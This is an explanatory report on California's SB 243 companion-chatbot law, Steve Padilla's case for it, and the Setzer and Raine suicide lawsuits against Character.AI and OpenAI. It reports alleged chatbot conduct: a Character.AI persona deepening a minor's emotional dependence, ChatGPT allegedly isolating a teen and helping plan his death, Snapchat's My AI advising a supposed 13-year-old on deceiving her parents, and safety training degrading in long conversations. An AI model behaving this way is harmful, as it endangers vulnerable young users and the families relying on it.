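# Steve Padilla's case for California's SB 243 and the teenage suicide cases behind it

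## What is SB 243, and why did Steve Padilla introduce it?

SB 243 is a California law on companion chatbots, AI systems that people talk to as they would to a friend or partner. Among other things, it requires their operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Supporters of the law often cited the deaths of two teenagers, Sewell Setzer III in Florida and Adam Raine in California, whose parents sued the companies behind the chatbots their sons had used.

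The law's author, Steve Padilla, is a Democrat who was elected to the California State Senate in 2022. His district includes Chula Vista, the Imperial Valley and the Coachella Valley. He was earlier the first Latino mayor of Chula Vista, according to his office's *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*. Some press reports confuse him with Alex Padilla, the US senator.

### Companion chatbots and general-purpose chatbots

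Replika, Kindroid and Character.AI are the best-known products of the kind Padilla had in mind. A new Replika user picks an avatar's gender, name and look and can be chatting with it within minutes. Government Technology's *California Lawmakers Worry AI Chatbots Harming Teens*, a reprint of a Sacramento Bee report from July 2025, distinguishes these apps from assistants such as ChatGPT because the apps' makers intend them to simulate a human, emotional connection. Companies sell general-purpose chatbots for many uses, such as writing or looking things up, but the Los Angeles Times (2025) noted that some users have had them play a virtual boyfriend or friend.

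The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for instance by sustaining a relationship over repeated conversations. This definition applies regardless of how the company advertises the product. A marked-up draft under the same title, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) as amended on 28 March, shows Padilla striking out an earlier definition that covered any "virtual character" with an apparent personality of its own. ChatGPT fits the new wording more easily than the old.

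Robert Boykin of TechNet, a technology trade group, complained that the bill's definition of "companion chatbot" could cover Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT. After the signing, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* still predicted uncertainty over which general-purpose products the law covers. The law's duties fall on the "operator", meaning whoever makes a companion chatbot platform available to users in California.

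### The four examples at the launch

Padilla introduced the bill on 30 January 2025 and publicised it over the next few days. Common Sense Media (2025), a children's advocacy group, endorsed it on 3 February. In his launch statement, reproduced by Symon (2025) in *Bill to Limit Youth Chatbot Usage Gains Support In The Senate*, Padilla described two incidents, a piece of research and a death.

The older incident involved a 10-year-old girl who, in Padilla's telling, asked "an AI bot" in 2021 for a fun challenge and got instructions for a dangerous stunt with a coin and an electrical outlet. The bot was Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Tom's Guide's *Alexa tells 10-year-old to touch penny to outlet* reported that the girl's mother, Kristin Livdahl, posted the reply on Twitter on 26 December 2021, and that it began "Here's something I found on the web". Alexa was reading out a search result.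 According to The Jerusalem Post, the website it quoted later said the text came from a January 2020 article warning parents about the stunt, so Alexa had repeated the description without the warning. Livdahl was in the room, nobody tried the stunt, and Amazon said it had fixed the error.

The Alexa incident was a real failure, but it had nothing to do with loneliness or attachment to a machine. Although the incident helped to promote the law, the enacted version almost certainly wouldn't cover an Alexa speaker that reads out web pages. It exempts stand-alone voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship with the user nor tend to stir emotions.

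The 2023 incident is more relevant. Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, signed up to Snapchat posing as a 13-year-old girl and told My AI, the app's built-in chatbot, about a relationship with a man 18 years older. Dazed reported that My AI welcomed the news and, although it mentioned safe sex, gave advice about a first sexual encounter. Tristan Harris published the results on Twitter on 10 March 2023, including the chatbot's tips for lying to the girl's parents about a trip with the man. Eleven days later, US senator Bennet (2023) cited that post in a letter to the heads of five technology companies. Padilla's summary is accurate enough, but the "researchers" were adults testing a product, and no child took part.

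According to Bennet, Snap promoted My AI as a help with trivia questions, birthday presents, hiking trips and dinner. That makes it a general-purpose chatbot inside a social media app, though a court might well find that it meets the law's broad definition of a companion chatbot. Even then, the closest duty in the enacted text only requires an operator to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from "directly stating that the minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct". It is not clear that this covers advice about a plan the user has already announced.

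Harris had ended his post with the line "Our kids are not a test lab". Padilla ended his statement with a similar line: "Our children are not lab rats for tech companies to experiment on."

Padilla cited a University of Cambridge study that he said had shown that children are likelier to see chatbots as quasi-human "and thus trust them more than adults". The study is by Nomisha Kurian, who was then finishing a doctorate on child wellbeing. According to the University of Cambridge's *AI Chatbots have shown they have an ‘empathy gap’*, she analysed reported cases in which AI systems had dealt badly with children, or with adults posing as children, using knowledge of how language models work and how children develop. She did not run an experiment. The university states that children are much more likely than adults to treat chatbots as human. Its closest support for Padilla's claim about trust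 is a finding from other research that children will disclose more about their mental health to a friendly-looking robot than to an adult. That finding is suggestive, but it concerns robots rather than chatbots.

Kurian's cases also include Alexa and My AI. Padilla's office quite likely took all three examples from a single Cambridge announcement. If so, they are much less independent than they appear in his statement.

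The remaining example is the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had become attached to a character on Character.AI and whose mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. It is the only one of the four examples that clearly involves a companion chatbot, and the only one in which a child was harmed. Adam Raine's case played no part in the launch because he died after Padilla introduced the bill.

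### The author's statement in April

By the bill's first hearing, on 8 April 2025, Padilla had narrowed his case. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the staff analysis that legislators read beforehand, includes a statement from him that no longer mentions Alexa or Snapchat. He wrote that experts consider companion chatbots "uniquely addictive" and that children are more vulnerable than adults to their isolating effects. He added that the Florida death had made it "evident just how dangerous this technology can be for children" and that the law was falling behind.

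He named no experts in the statement, and "uniquely" is a strong word, since it ranks chatbots above social media and everything else that competes for a teenager's time. He also called the Florida death "one of many cases", but the committee's staff described only one other case in detail. It involved a 17-year-old with autism whose family said he withdrew from them and began to harm himself while using Character.AI. His mother had also sued. So the record of harm from companion chatbots at that point was mainly two families' allegations, which no court had yet tested.

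### Washington and the precedent of social media

Padilla also argued that states should be free to regulate AI. In early summer 2025, Congress was considering a budget bill that would have barred them from doing so for ten years. On the day the full state Senate first voted on SB 243, he told Axios that he couldn't think of a "more irresponsible or stupid thing to do". Asked whether states should sue if the ban passed, he didn't rule anything out. He explained, "We missed an opportunity with the advent of social media," and said there was still time to act on chatbots.

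He was right that the federal government had little to replace state law with. When the Future of Privacy Forum surveyed chatbot legislation that October, several states had enacted laws, but the federal bill it cited, the GUARD Act, had just been introduced. That bill would ban AI companions for minors.

Padilla was still comparing chatbots to social media in 2026, when he promoted a follow-up bill in his office's *Nation’s Strongest Chatbot Protections for Children Advance in California Legislature*. The comparison has some merit as a lesson about timing. California eventually legislated on social media, but the three laws that the Judiciary Committee's staff listed, passed in 2022 and 2024, were all in litigation by the spring of 2025. The comparison also assumes what Padilla needed to show, that chatbots harm children in the way he believes social media did.

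In one respect, chatbot companies are easier to hold liable than social media companies. Rob Eleveld of the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that backed the bill, pointed out that social media companies have escaped liability by arguing that they only carry other people's messages. A chatbot's words come from the product itself, so he thinks ordinary product liability law should apply.

On the Senate floor, Padilla called the technology "a powerful educational and research tool", and he never proposed to ban it. But he said that the industry, if left alone, has an incentive to capture young people's attention and hold it at the expense of their real relationships.

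### What the law requires

The bill's scope changed during 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill establishing obligations for chatbots used by minors (SB 243)* describes the version of 30 January as a measure about minors. By 28 March the duties covered all users. The enacted law applies some duties to all users and others only to minors.

| Duty | Draft of 28 March 2025 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
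| Notice that the chatbot is AI | All users, at the start of every interaction | All users, if a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human; known minors in every case |
| Reminder every three hours | All users | Known minors only, with a prompt to take a break |
| Crisis protocol | All users | All users, and wider in content |
| Annual report to the state | Counts of suicidal ideation detected, and of times the chatbot raised the subject | Count of crisis referrals, and a description of protocols, from 1 July 2027 |
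| Third-party audits | Regular | None |
| Warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | All users | All users |
| Limits on sexual content | None | Known minors only |
| Private right of action | At least $1,000 per violation | The same |

The draft also had a clause against variable rewards, meaning rewards at unpredictable intervals, and the enacted law has no such clause.

The disclosure requirement shrank the most. The March version of the bill would have shown every user a notice at the start of a conversation and another every three hours. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce called such reminders unnecessary for general-purpose models. The final text requires no notice for an adult who can tell that the chatbot is a machine.

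The three-hour reminder and the limits on sexual content apply only to users the operator "knows" are minors. The Future of Privacy Forum observed that what counts as knowing may depend on what information the company collects about its users. Replika asks for a user's age once, at sign-up, and does not check the answer. Gus Stevenson, an adviser to technology companies, had predicted this problem in February, when he told Symon that children always click the box saying they are 18 or older. A 14-year-old who gives a false age may get only the protections that adults get, which is a serious weakness in a law that Padilla justified by the vulnerability of children.

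The crisis protocol requirement, by contrast, became stricter. The March draft required a procedure for suicidal ideation "expressed by a user", including referral to a hotline or text line. The enacted law keeps the referral and adds that the protocol must aim to prevent the chatbot itself from producing content about suicide or self-harm. An operator may not let its chatbot engage with users without a protocol, and must publish the protocol's details on its website. But the law sets no standard for how often the protocol has to work. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposed the bill on free speech grounds, had complained in the spring that nobody could tell what would count as a sufficient protocol. Operators may also have to analyse and keep very personal conversations to spot users at risk, which would reduce users' privacy.

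The March draft would have required operators to tell the Department of Health Care Services how many times a chatbot brought up suicide with a user. This was the most useful number in the reporting requirements because it bore directly on Padilla's claim that these products can be dangerous, but the enacted law dropped it. Operators must instead report the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, for publication. A high number of referrals could mean that many users were in distress or only that the operator's detector was sensitive. Operators must measure suicidal ideation using "evidence-based methods", which the law does not define.

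The final law dropped the audits, so the state relies on what operators report about themselves. In April the Judiciary Committee's staff had suggested making clear that the auditor must be independent.

Enforcement therefore depends mostly on the private right of action, which lets an injured person sue without waiting for the state to act. Someone injured by a violation can seek a court order against the operator, legal fees, and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Diane Dixon, a Republican Assembly member, voted for the bill even though she thought this provision could punish companies for harmless glitches.

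### Passage

All seven of the bill's sponsors were Democrats, but it drew Republican votes throughout. LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025) records that the Assembly passed it 59 to 1 on 10 September 2025 and that the Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments 33 to 3 the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October. At about the same time he vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, because he feared it could amount to a total ban. It would have kept companion chatbots from minors unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm and other dangerous behaviour.

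SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, was the first US law on AI companions with protections specific to minors. Padilla's office called it the first law of its kind in the nation, but New York had enacted rules for AI companions earlier in 2025, with a similar duty to respond to signs of self-harm.

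## What happened to Sewell Setzer III, and what did his mother ask California to do?

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide on 28 February 2024. For about ten months he had been talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app where people chat with AI versions of celebrities and fictional characters, including ones that users invent. His mother, Megan Garcia, who is a lawyer, sued the company that October. Most of what the public knows about his use of the app comes from her lawsuit, which never went to trial.

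Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarized Garcia's account in her May 2025 order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025). Conway was deciding whether to dismiss the case, so she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true.

Garcia alleged that Sewell downloaded the app on 14 April 2023. He talked to several chatbots, including a teacher and a "licensed CBT therapist", but mostly to imitations of *Game of Thrones* characters such as Daenerys Targaryen. She alleged that he was addicted within a couple of months. He spent more time alone in his bedroom, left the school basketball team and began paying $9.99 a month for the premium version. His schoolwork and mental health got worse, and his parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder. The therapist didn't know about Character.AI and blamed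 social media. On 23 February 2024 his parents took away his phone until the end of the school year. He found it five days later and sent his last messages to the Daenerys character.

The best evidence of his attachment is an undated journal entry in which he wrote that he could not go a single day without the character, and that both of them became depressed when they were apart. The word "addicted" is Garcia's, not a clinician's, and Conway stated it as fact in her order only because of the assumption she had to make. The sequence of events fits Garcia's view that the app made her son ill, but it would also fit a boy who was becoming unhappy for other reasons and increasingly used the app as a refuge.

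### What the published chats show

Garcia's lawyers highlighted one exchange in which Sewell wrote that the world was cruel and that he was meaningless in it, but that he would keep living and trying to get back to Daenerys. He asked the character not to hurt herself either. The character promised not to, then asked him to stay faithful and ignore the romantic interest of other women. Other excerpts contain romantic and sexual role-play. Garcia calls this grooming, while Character.AI's lawyers argued that the complaint did not describe simulated sexual activity as Florida law defines it.

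California Senate Judiciary Committee staff reprinted another exchange from The New York Times. Sewell, using the name Daenero, wrote that he sometimes thought about killing himself. When the character asked why, he answered that he wanted to be free from the world and from himself. It replied, "Don't talk like that. I won't let you hurt yourself, or leave me," and added that it would die if it lost him. He suggested that they might die together.

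In this exchange, the chatbot objected strongly to the idea of Setzer's suicide, so it did not only encourage him. But it spoke as a jealous lover and made his staying alive a matter of loyalty to the character. The published exchange includes no crisis line and no suggestion that he talk to a person. When Padilla's bill became law, his office stated that the bot had been unable to respond with empathy or with resources. The published chats match the claim about resources better than the claim about empathy.

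The ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* quotes a different, worse reply. It also starts by telling him not to talk that way, but its next sentence, read literally, dismisses a reason not to kill himself. That sentence contains a double negative and may be garbled, but no suicidal child should receive it either way.

In their last messages, Sewell promised to come home to the character, and it asked him to do so as soon as possible. He asked what it would say if he could come home right now, and it answered, "please do my sweet king". Garcia infers that the chatbot was urging her son to die. In the messages Conway quoted from that night, Sewell first mentioned coming home, and neither he nor the chatbot mentioned death. A person who remembered his earlier messages might have understood what he meant. The excerpts do not show whether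 the software still had access to those messages, and welcoming a lover home is an ordinary line for a romantic role-play character. The excerpts are therefore better evidence that the app failed to recognise an emergency than that it encouraged a suicide.

Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, told a US Senate subcommittee that September that her son had written other messages in his final minutes. Her lawyers had read them, but she had not been allowed to, because the company claimed them as confidential "trade secrets". In a court filing attached to her testimony, her lawyers described one message, which is blacked out in the public copy, as their most significant evidence so far that the chatbot had caused his death.

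### The lawsuit

Garcia filed her complaint, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024), in federal court in Florida on 22 October 2024. Sewell's father later joined as a plaintiff. The defendants were Google, Character.AI's maker Character Technologies, and that company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas.

Two of the claims relied on strict product liability, under which a company can owe damages for a defective product even without proof that it was careless. Garcia argued that the app's design was defective and that the company had failed to warn children and parents of the danger. She claimed the company was negligent because it had not taken reasonable care with young customers whom it knew, or should have known, the app would harm. The wrongful death claim sought compensation for the death and required proof that the defendants' wrongdoing had caused it. Her other claims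 included deceptive trade practices.

In her account, the main design defect was that the characters seemed too human. They wrote "Uhm", displayed typing dots and often insisted that they were real people. The complaint lists eight changes the company could make, such as removing "I" and "me" from the characters' vocabulary, making disclaimers more prominent and restricting explicit material to adults. Garcia's lawyers presented these only as examples, but the list does not include a crisis protocol, which later became the centre of her case in California.

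Since users write the descriptions of many characters, the company could have tried to blame users for what the characters said. Garcia's side ran about two hours of tests to counter that defense in advance. They created a character instructed never to kiss anyone, and after a few exchanges she "kissed" the tester. Another character, which was supposed never to swear, supplied a list of swear words on request. The tests show that a user's instructions did not reliably control the app, though two hours of testing by one party to a lawsuit can't establish how it usually behaved.

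Garcia sued Google because the technology had originated there. She claimed that Google had supplied a component of a defective product and knowingly helped put it on the market. Shazeer and De Freitas had worked at Google on LaMDA, a conversational AI model. Garcia alleged that Google refused to release LaMDA in 2021, citing safety and fairness, and that the two men left that November to launch something similar on their own. Google began supplying their company with cloud computing in May 2023, the month after Sewell joined. In August 2024 it licensed the company's model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired both founders.

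Google answered that it was only an investor and service provider and had neither made nor distributed Character.AI. Shazeer stated in a sworn declaration that the new model contained no proprietary Google code or data, and that Microsoft and Oracle had provided most of the company's computing power until March 2023. His lawyers denied that Google's safety policies had anything to do with his leaving. Garcia quoted Shazeer's remark in an interview that he wanted to "build this thing and launch as fast as we can", which shows that he was in a hurry but not that he knew the app was dangerous.

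### What the judge decided in May 2025

In January 2025 Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that its characters' output is speech, that users have a constitutional right to receive it, and that the First Amendment therefore barred all of Garcia's claims. The company compared its characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court has protected as speech. According to the ABA Journal, it also compared the case to a 1980s product liability suit against the singer Ozzy Osbourne.

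Conway let almost the entire case go ahead. She agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights, but wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage, because the defendants had relied on analogies without explaining why words generated by a language model express anything. She left open whether the output is speech. The free speech group FIRE, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, called her analysis "cursory". The criticism has some merit, since her analysis depended on whether the output is expressive and she gave little guidance on how to tell.

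She also had to decide whether an app is a product at all, because courts generally don't apply product liability to words and ideas. She ruled that Character.AI is a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concern the app's design, such as its lack of age checks or its human mannerisms, and not the ideas expressed in it. A jury would have had trouble separating the two at a trial, because what the Daenerys character wrote about suicide looks like content, while the choice to make it sound like a devoted girlfriend looks like design.

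Conway found that Garcia had alleged enough to proceed against Google, and that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control. She dismissed one claim, intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the conduct had targeted Sewell and not his mother. She postponed deciding whether a Florida court had power over the two founders, who said they had no ties to the state.

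Conway considered only whether the allegations, if true, would support a lawsuit. She did not find that the app was defective or that anyone had been negligent. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a sceptical commentary on the ruling, Goldman suggested that early wins like this may give plaintiffs false hope about how such cases will end.

### The settlement

Garcia agreed to settle her case with Character.AI, its two founders and Google, according to a court filing of 7 January 2026. Duffy reported the agreement for CNN in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The defendants also settled four other cases, from New York, Colorado and Texas, and did not disclose the terms of any of the settlements. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that the parties had reached a "settlement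 in principle" and that the filings contained no admission of liability.

The court then dismissed the case. It gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. That period would have ended in early April 2026. It is unclear whether they completed the settlement.

No court ruled on what caused Sewell's death. In September 2025, Garcia's lawyers argued that it was too early to require proof of causation, and the parties settled four months before the deadline for gathering evidence.

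### Garcia and Padilla in Sacramento

Garcia joined Padilla in Sacramento twice while the lawsuit was under way, first for a press conference on 8 April 2025, before the Senate Judiciary Committee heard SB 243. According to Government Technology's *California Lawmakers Consider Possible Dangers of AI Chatbots*, she said companion chatbots "encourage self-harm" and draw vulnerable users into sexual conversations. She saw the bill as a beginning and said a "comprehensive regulatory framework" would be needed over time. Padilla said the bill targeted product design that is "inherently dangerous". Pluribus News' *Lawmakers address risks of companion chatbots* also quoted him as saying it would be "highly irresponsible" to leave vulnerable users without guardrails. The committee approved the bill that day.

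Garcia returned on 8 July for another press conference and a hearing of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Padilla told the committee that chatbots "exist in a regulatory vacuum" and that the states had to act because the federal government would not. Garcia testified that her son had told the chatbot he was considering suicide, and that it never referred him to a crisis line or told him it was an AI. The Transparency Coalition's *Heartbreaking testimony in California Assembly for AI companion chatbot bill SB 243* (2025) reproduces her testimony, and StateScoop's *Citing risk to kids, California bill targets controversial AI ‘companion’ chatbots* (2025) records her making the same point to reporters. She told the committee that if a similar law had existed, with suicide protocols in place, "he might still be alive today".

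Padilla's office later stated that she had testified at "multiple hearings". Her words are on record only for the July hearing. The other was probably the Judiciary Committee's hearing in April. Padilla wrote in an August letter to his colleagues that she had joined him twice that year to advocate for the bill (Office of Senator Padilla, *Letter to Colleague SB 243*, 2025), but press reports from April place her only at the press conference.

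She asked much more of Congress than of California. In her Senate testimony that September, she called for age checks, safety testing, a right for parents to their children's data, and a ban on "romantic or sensual" chatbot output for children.

### Character.AI's response

Character.AI spokeswoman Chelsea Harrison said in April 2025 that the company took safety seriously, wanted to offer "a space that is engaging and safe" and welcomed working with lawmakers. She pointed to a new tool that let parents see how much time their teenagers spent on the app. The company also said it moderated harmful content, directed certain users to a crisis line and ran a separate model for minors. Its public statements did not attack SB 243.

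Until the summer of 2024, app stores listed Character.AI as suitable for children aged 12 and over. In October 2025, the month SB 243 became law, the company announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters and introduce age checks. It acknowledged that people had raised questions about how teenagers should use the technology. Nolan reported that the families' lawyers doubted how well the company would carry out the ban, and worried about how suddenly losing the characters would affect teenagers who depended on them.

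On paper, the company's change goes much further than SB 243, which lets minors keep talking to companion chatbots. If the age checks work, a boy in Sewell's position could no longer have the conversations his mother sued over. The company made the change while facing several lawsuits and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, so it is hard to say how much the California bill contributed.

### Would a law like SB 243 have saved him?

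SB 243 would not have protected Sewell even if it had been in force, because it covers platforms made available to users in California and he lived in Florida. He would have benefited only if Florida had passed a similar law or the company had applied California's rules everywhere. Garcia was careful to speak of a "similar" law, so it is fair to ask how the same duties would have affected him.

The crisis protocol is the duty that best fits Sewell's case. He wrote plainly that he thought about killing himself, and almost any detector would have caught that. The company would then have had to show him a referral to a crisis service, whatever age he had given. The enacted law would also have required a protocol for keeping the chatbot from producing suicide content, which bears on the reply that the ABA Journal quoted. His last published messages never mention suicide, so software that checked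 each message separately would probably have missed them. If the blacked-out message explicitly mentioned suicide, a referral might have appeared minutes before he died.

The other duties would have helped less. Garcia alleged that the company knew her son was a minor, so he would probably have received the notice that the chatbot is an AI and the three-hour reminder to take a break. But according to her complaint, the app already warned in small type that everything the characters say is made up. Her lawyers argued that the warning was hard to see and that the characters contradicted it. A clearer notice might have helped a little, though his journal entry suggests that a notice would not easily have broken his attachment. Her lawyers put average use at two hours a day in 2023, and a user who stopped after two hours would not have seen the reminder.

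SB 243's limits on sexual content would hardly have applied to the role-play that Conway quoted. They cover chatbots that directly tell a minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct. In those excerpts, one character tells Sewell to come closer and another tells him to stay faithful, but neither tells him to do anything sexually explicit. The law also doesn't require a company to alert a parent, although Garcia told the Senate that the lack of such alerts was one of the app's failings. She alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the danger. The law's warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors could have informed her, but only if she had seen it.

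In July she testified for a broader version of the bill. The California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), an analysis of the text as amended on 3 July, describes a duty to take reasonable steps against "engagement-maximizing strategies" that manipulate users emotionally. Having a character ask a lonely boy to promise fidelity might have counted as such a strategy. Legislators removed that duty before the final vote.

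Nobody can know whether a referral would have changed what Sewell did. He might have called the number, or he might have closed the message and carried on. His parents were worried about him and he had seen a therapist, but neither they nor the therapist had learned what he was telling the chatbot. A crisis message would at least have shown him another source of help when he disclosed that he was suicidal. That supports Garcia's claim, which was only that a referral might have made a difference.

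## What did Adam Raine's death change in Padilla's argument?

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Rancho Santa Margarita in southern California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, according to Edelson PC (2026), the law firm that represents his parents. His death can't have prompted SB 243, which had been introduced ten weeks earlier and had its first hearing three days before he died. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on 26 August, about two weeks before the Legislature's final votes on the bill. Padilla could now cite a death in his own state that involved a general-purpose chatbot rather than a companion app.

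### The parents' case

Adam started using ChatGPT for help with homework. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), his parents allege that the conversations then became friendlier, he began to talk about his life, and ChatGPT moved into "the role of confidant and therapist". They allege that it presented itself as the only one who understood him and isolated him from his family. By January 2025, they say, it was discussing suicide methods with him, and by April it was helping him plan his death. They also allege that OpenAI never stopped the conversations, even though its monitoring system flagged more than 200 of his mentions of suicide and the company used the same technology to block requests for copyrighted material.

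Raine's parents made seven legal claims in *Raine v. OpenAI, Complaint* (2025). Four are for defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict product liability and negligence, much like Megan Garcia's claims against Character.AI. The others are for unfair competition under California law, wrongful death, and a survival action, which lets a dead person's estate bring the claims he could have brought himself. The parents also sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that the trial would be about whether the company rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market to win the AI race.

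The campaign regularly cited the complaint's claim that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because ChatGPT tends to write much longer messages than its users and a message urging someone to call a suicide hotline also counts as a mention. The 200 flagged messages are more damaging, if the parents can prove them, because they would show that the company's software had detected the danger.

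### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI responded in court on 25 November 2025, calling the death "a tragedy" but denying that ChatGPT had caused it (Claims Journal, 2025). According to the company, Adam told the chatbot that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it and that people he trusted had ignored his repeated requests for help. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times.

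OpenAI also blamed Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduced OpenAI's argument that its terms of use forbid asking ChatGPT for advice about self-harm, and that users agree not to treat its output as their only source of truth. Edelson replied that OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". Edelson's argument is stronger. OpenAI listed "unforeseeable use" among its defences, but it trains ChatGPT to refer people to crisis lines, so it must have foreseen that suicidal people would talk to it.

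The argument about Adam's history is more serious. Maria Raine has since testified that she and her husband believe he would never have been suicidal without ChatGPT, but what OpenAI attributes to Adam contradicts that. The public can't check who is right because OpenAI filed its chat extracts under seal, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI says teen circumvented ChatGPT safeguards before suicide* (2025). Both sides have chosen their excerpts from months of conversation. But even if OpenAI is right about how Adam's suicidal thoughts began, that does not answer the charge that the chatbot later encouraged them and helped him act on them, because safeguards are meant to protect teenagers with a history of such thoughts.

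### The letter of 27 August

Padilla wrote to every member of the Legislature the day after Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI. In the letter (Office of Senator Steve Padilla, 2025), he retold the complaint's account, attributing some of it with the phrase "according to court filings" and stating the rest as fact. OpenAI had not yet answered the suit. In January 2026 his office still wrote that ChatGPT had "allegedly" encouraged Adam, but its releases later that year dropped the word.

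Padilla's main request was that SB 243 keep covering "general-purpose models like ChatGPT, which are regularly used as companion chatbots". He had launched the bill seven months earlier with a story about a boy and a *Game of Thrones* character, and a legislator could easily have concluded that the problem was confined to romantic role-play apps. Adam's case made that much harder to believe. The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* argues further that the suit "demonstrates systemic issues across AI chatbot products". One family's untested allegations can't demonstrate that, but they do make it implausible that a product is safe for a lonely teenager merely because its maker sells it for other purposes.

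Some of the letter's other arguments are less well supported. Padilla quoted Altman as saying, on the day Adam died, that companies learn to build safe systems by "deploying them to the world", and took this to mean that they test safety on their users, which is a fair, though harsh, reading. He also cited OpenAI's figure of more than 9 million weekly users in California as a sign of its reach among the young, but the age groups he listed, 18 to 24 and 25 to 34, include only adults. The letter gives no figure for children.

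Padilla also told his colleagues that the bill would prevent "addictive engagement patterns". Legislators removed the engagement duty before the final vote, so the law that passed two weeks later lacked the provision most relevant to the complaint's account of a homework helper that became a confidant.

### Does the law cover ChatGPT?

TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had argued that the bill's reminders were unnecessary for general-purpose chatbots. Adam's case doesn't refute that. He came to ChatGPT for schoolwork and presumably knew that it was software, so reminding him would have added little. But if the complaint is even roughly accurate, a general-purpose chatbot needs a crisis protocol as much as any companion app does, and probably more, since far more people use ChatGPT.

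The enacted definition very likely covers ChatGPT, since it depends on whether a product can meet a user's social needs, not on how the company markets it. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, business operations or technical assistance, but this is little help to OpenAI because people use ChatGPT for many other things. An operator could still argue that answering a user's questions warmly is not the same as sustaining a relationship, and a court may have to decide. By his parents' account, Adam confided in ChatGPT for months, which gives Padilla a very strong example of such a relationship.

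### More than a hundred referrals

Padilla wrote that Adam "was reaching out for help, but did not get it". His mother said something similar in 2026: "Nothing happened. No one was notified." OpenAI says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Storyboard18 reported that he used the chatbot for around nine months, which would average about one referral every three days.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a chatbot can recommend a hotline and then continue the conversation, which is what the parents object to. Fortune reported their allegation that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the exchanges were but did not end them. The parents say this was because the company put engagement and session length ahead of Adam's safety, a motive they have yet to prove.

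On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI said that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". Padilla quoted this statement in his letter and introduced it as an admission that the safeguards "were inadequate", which is stronger than what OpenAI wrote. The admission is still significant. A teenager who confides in a chatbot for months will have long conversations, so the safeguards are weakest for the users who depend on the product most.

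This is awkward for SB 243, whose crisis protocol centres on referral, the one thing OpenAI can show it did. By the parents' own figures, the monitoring system repeatedly flagged Adam's messages, so detection doesn't seem to have been the problem either. If the parents are right, the failure came after detection, when the chatbot kept talking and no human stepped in. The law doesn't require the company to end the conversation or call anyone.

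The annual count of crisis referrals could even make a company in OpenAI's position look good. More than 100 referrals to one boy would raise the total, but readers couldn't tell from it that he had died.

The law's rule against chatbots producing suicide content fits the case better, because if ChatGPT helped a user plan his death, any protocol would clearly have failed. But the law doesn't require anyone to test the protocol in long conversations. An operator could publish a sensible protocol on its website and still run a chatbot that stops following it several hours into a conversation.

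Referral may still be worth requiring. Garcia argued that her son never received one, and a single message might matter to someone who has told nobody else. But Adam's case suggests that the law should require more than a referral.

### The veto and the ballot initiative

AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, went further than SB 243, but Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. It required that chatbots open to minors not be foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm. After what OpenAI had written in August about its safeguards degrading, it is hard to see how ChatGPT could have met that test. This makes Newsom's worry about a total ban look reasonable. It is also the best argument for the bill, since OpenAI had described the weakness that Bauer-Kahan wanted to keep away from children.

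Newsom urged the industry and child advocates to keep negotiating. That December OpenAI announced a ballot initiative that would have written SB 243's language into the state constitution and required a two-thirds vote in both houses for any further chatbot protections. In his office's *Senator Padilla Condemns OpenAI Effort to Stifle Chatbot Protections*, Padilla called the plan "cynically designed to hijack my legislation" and described his law as only "a first step".

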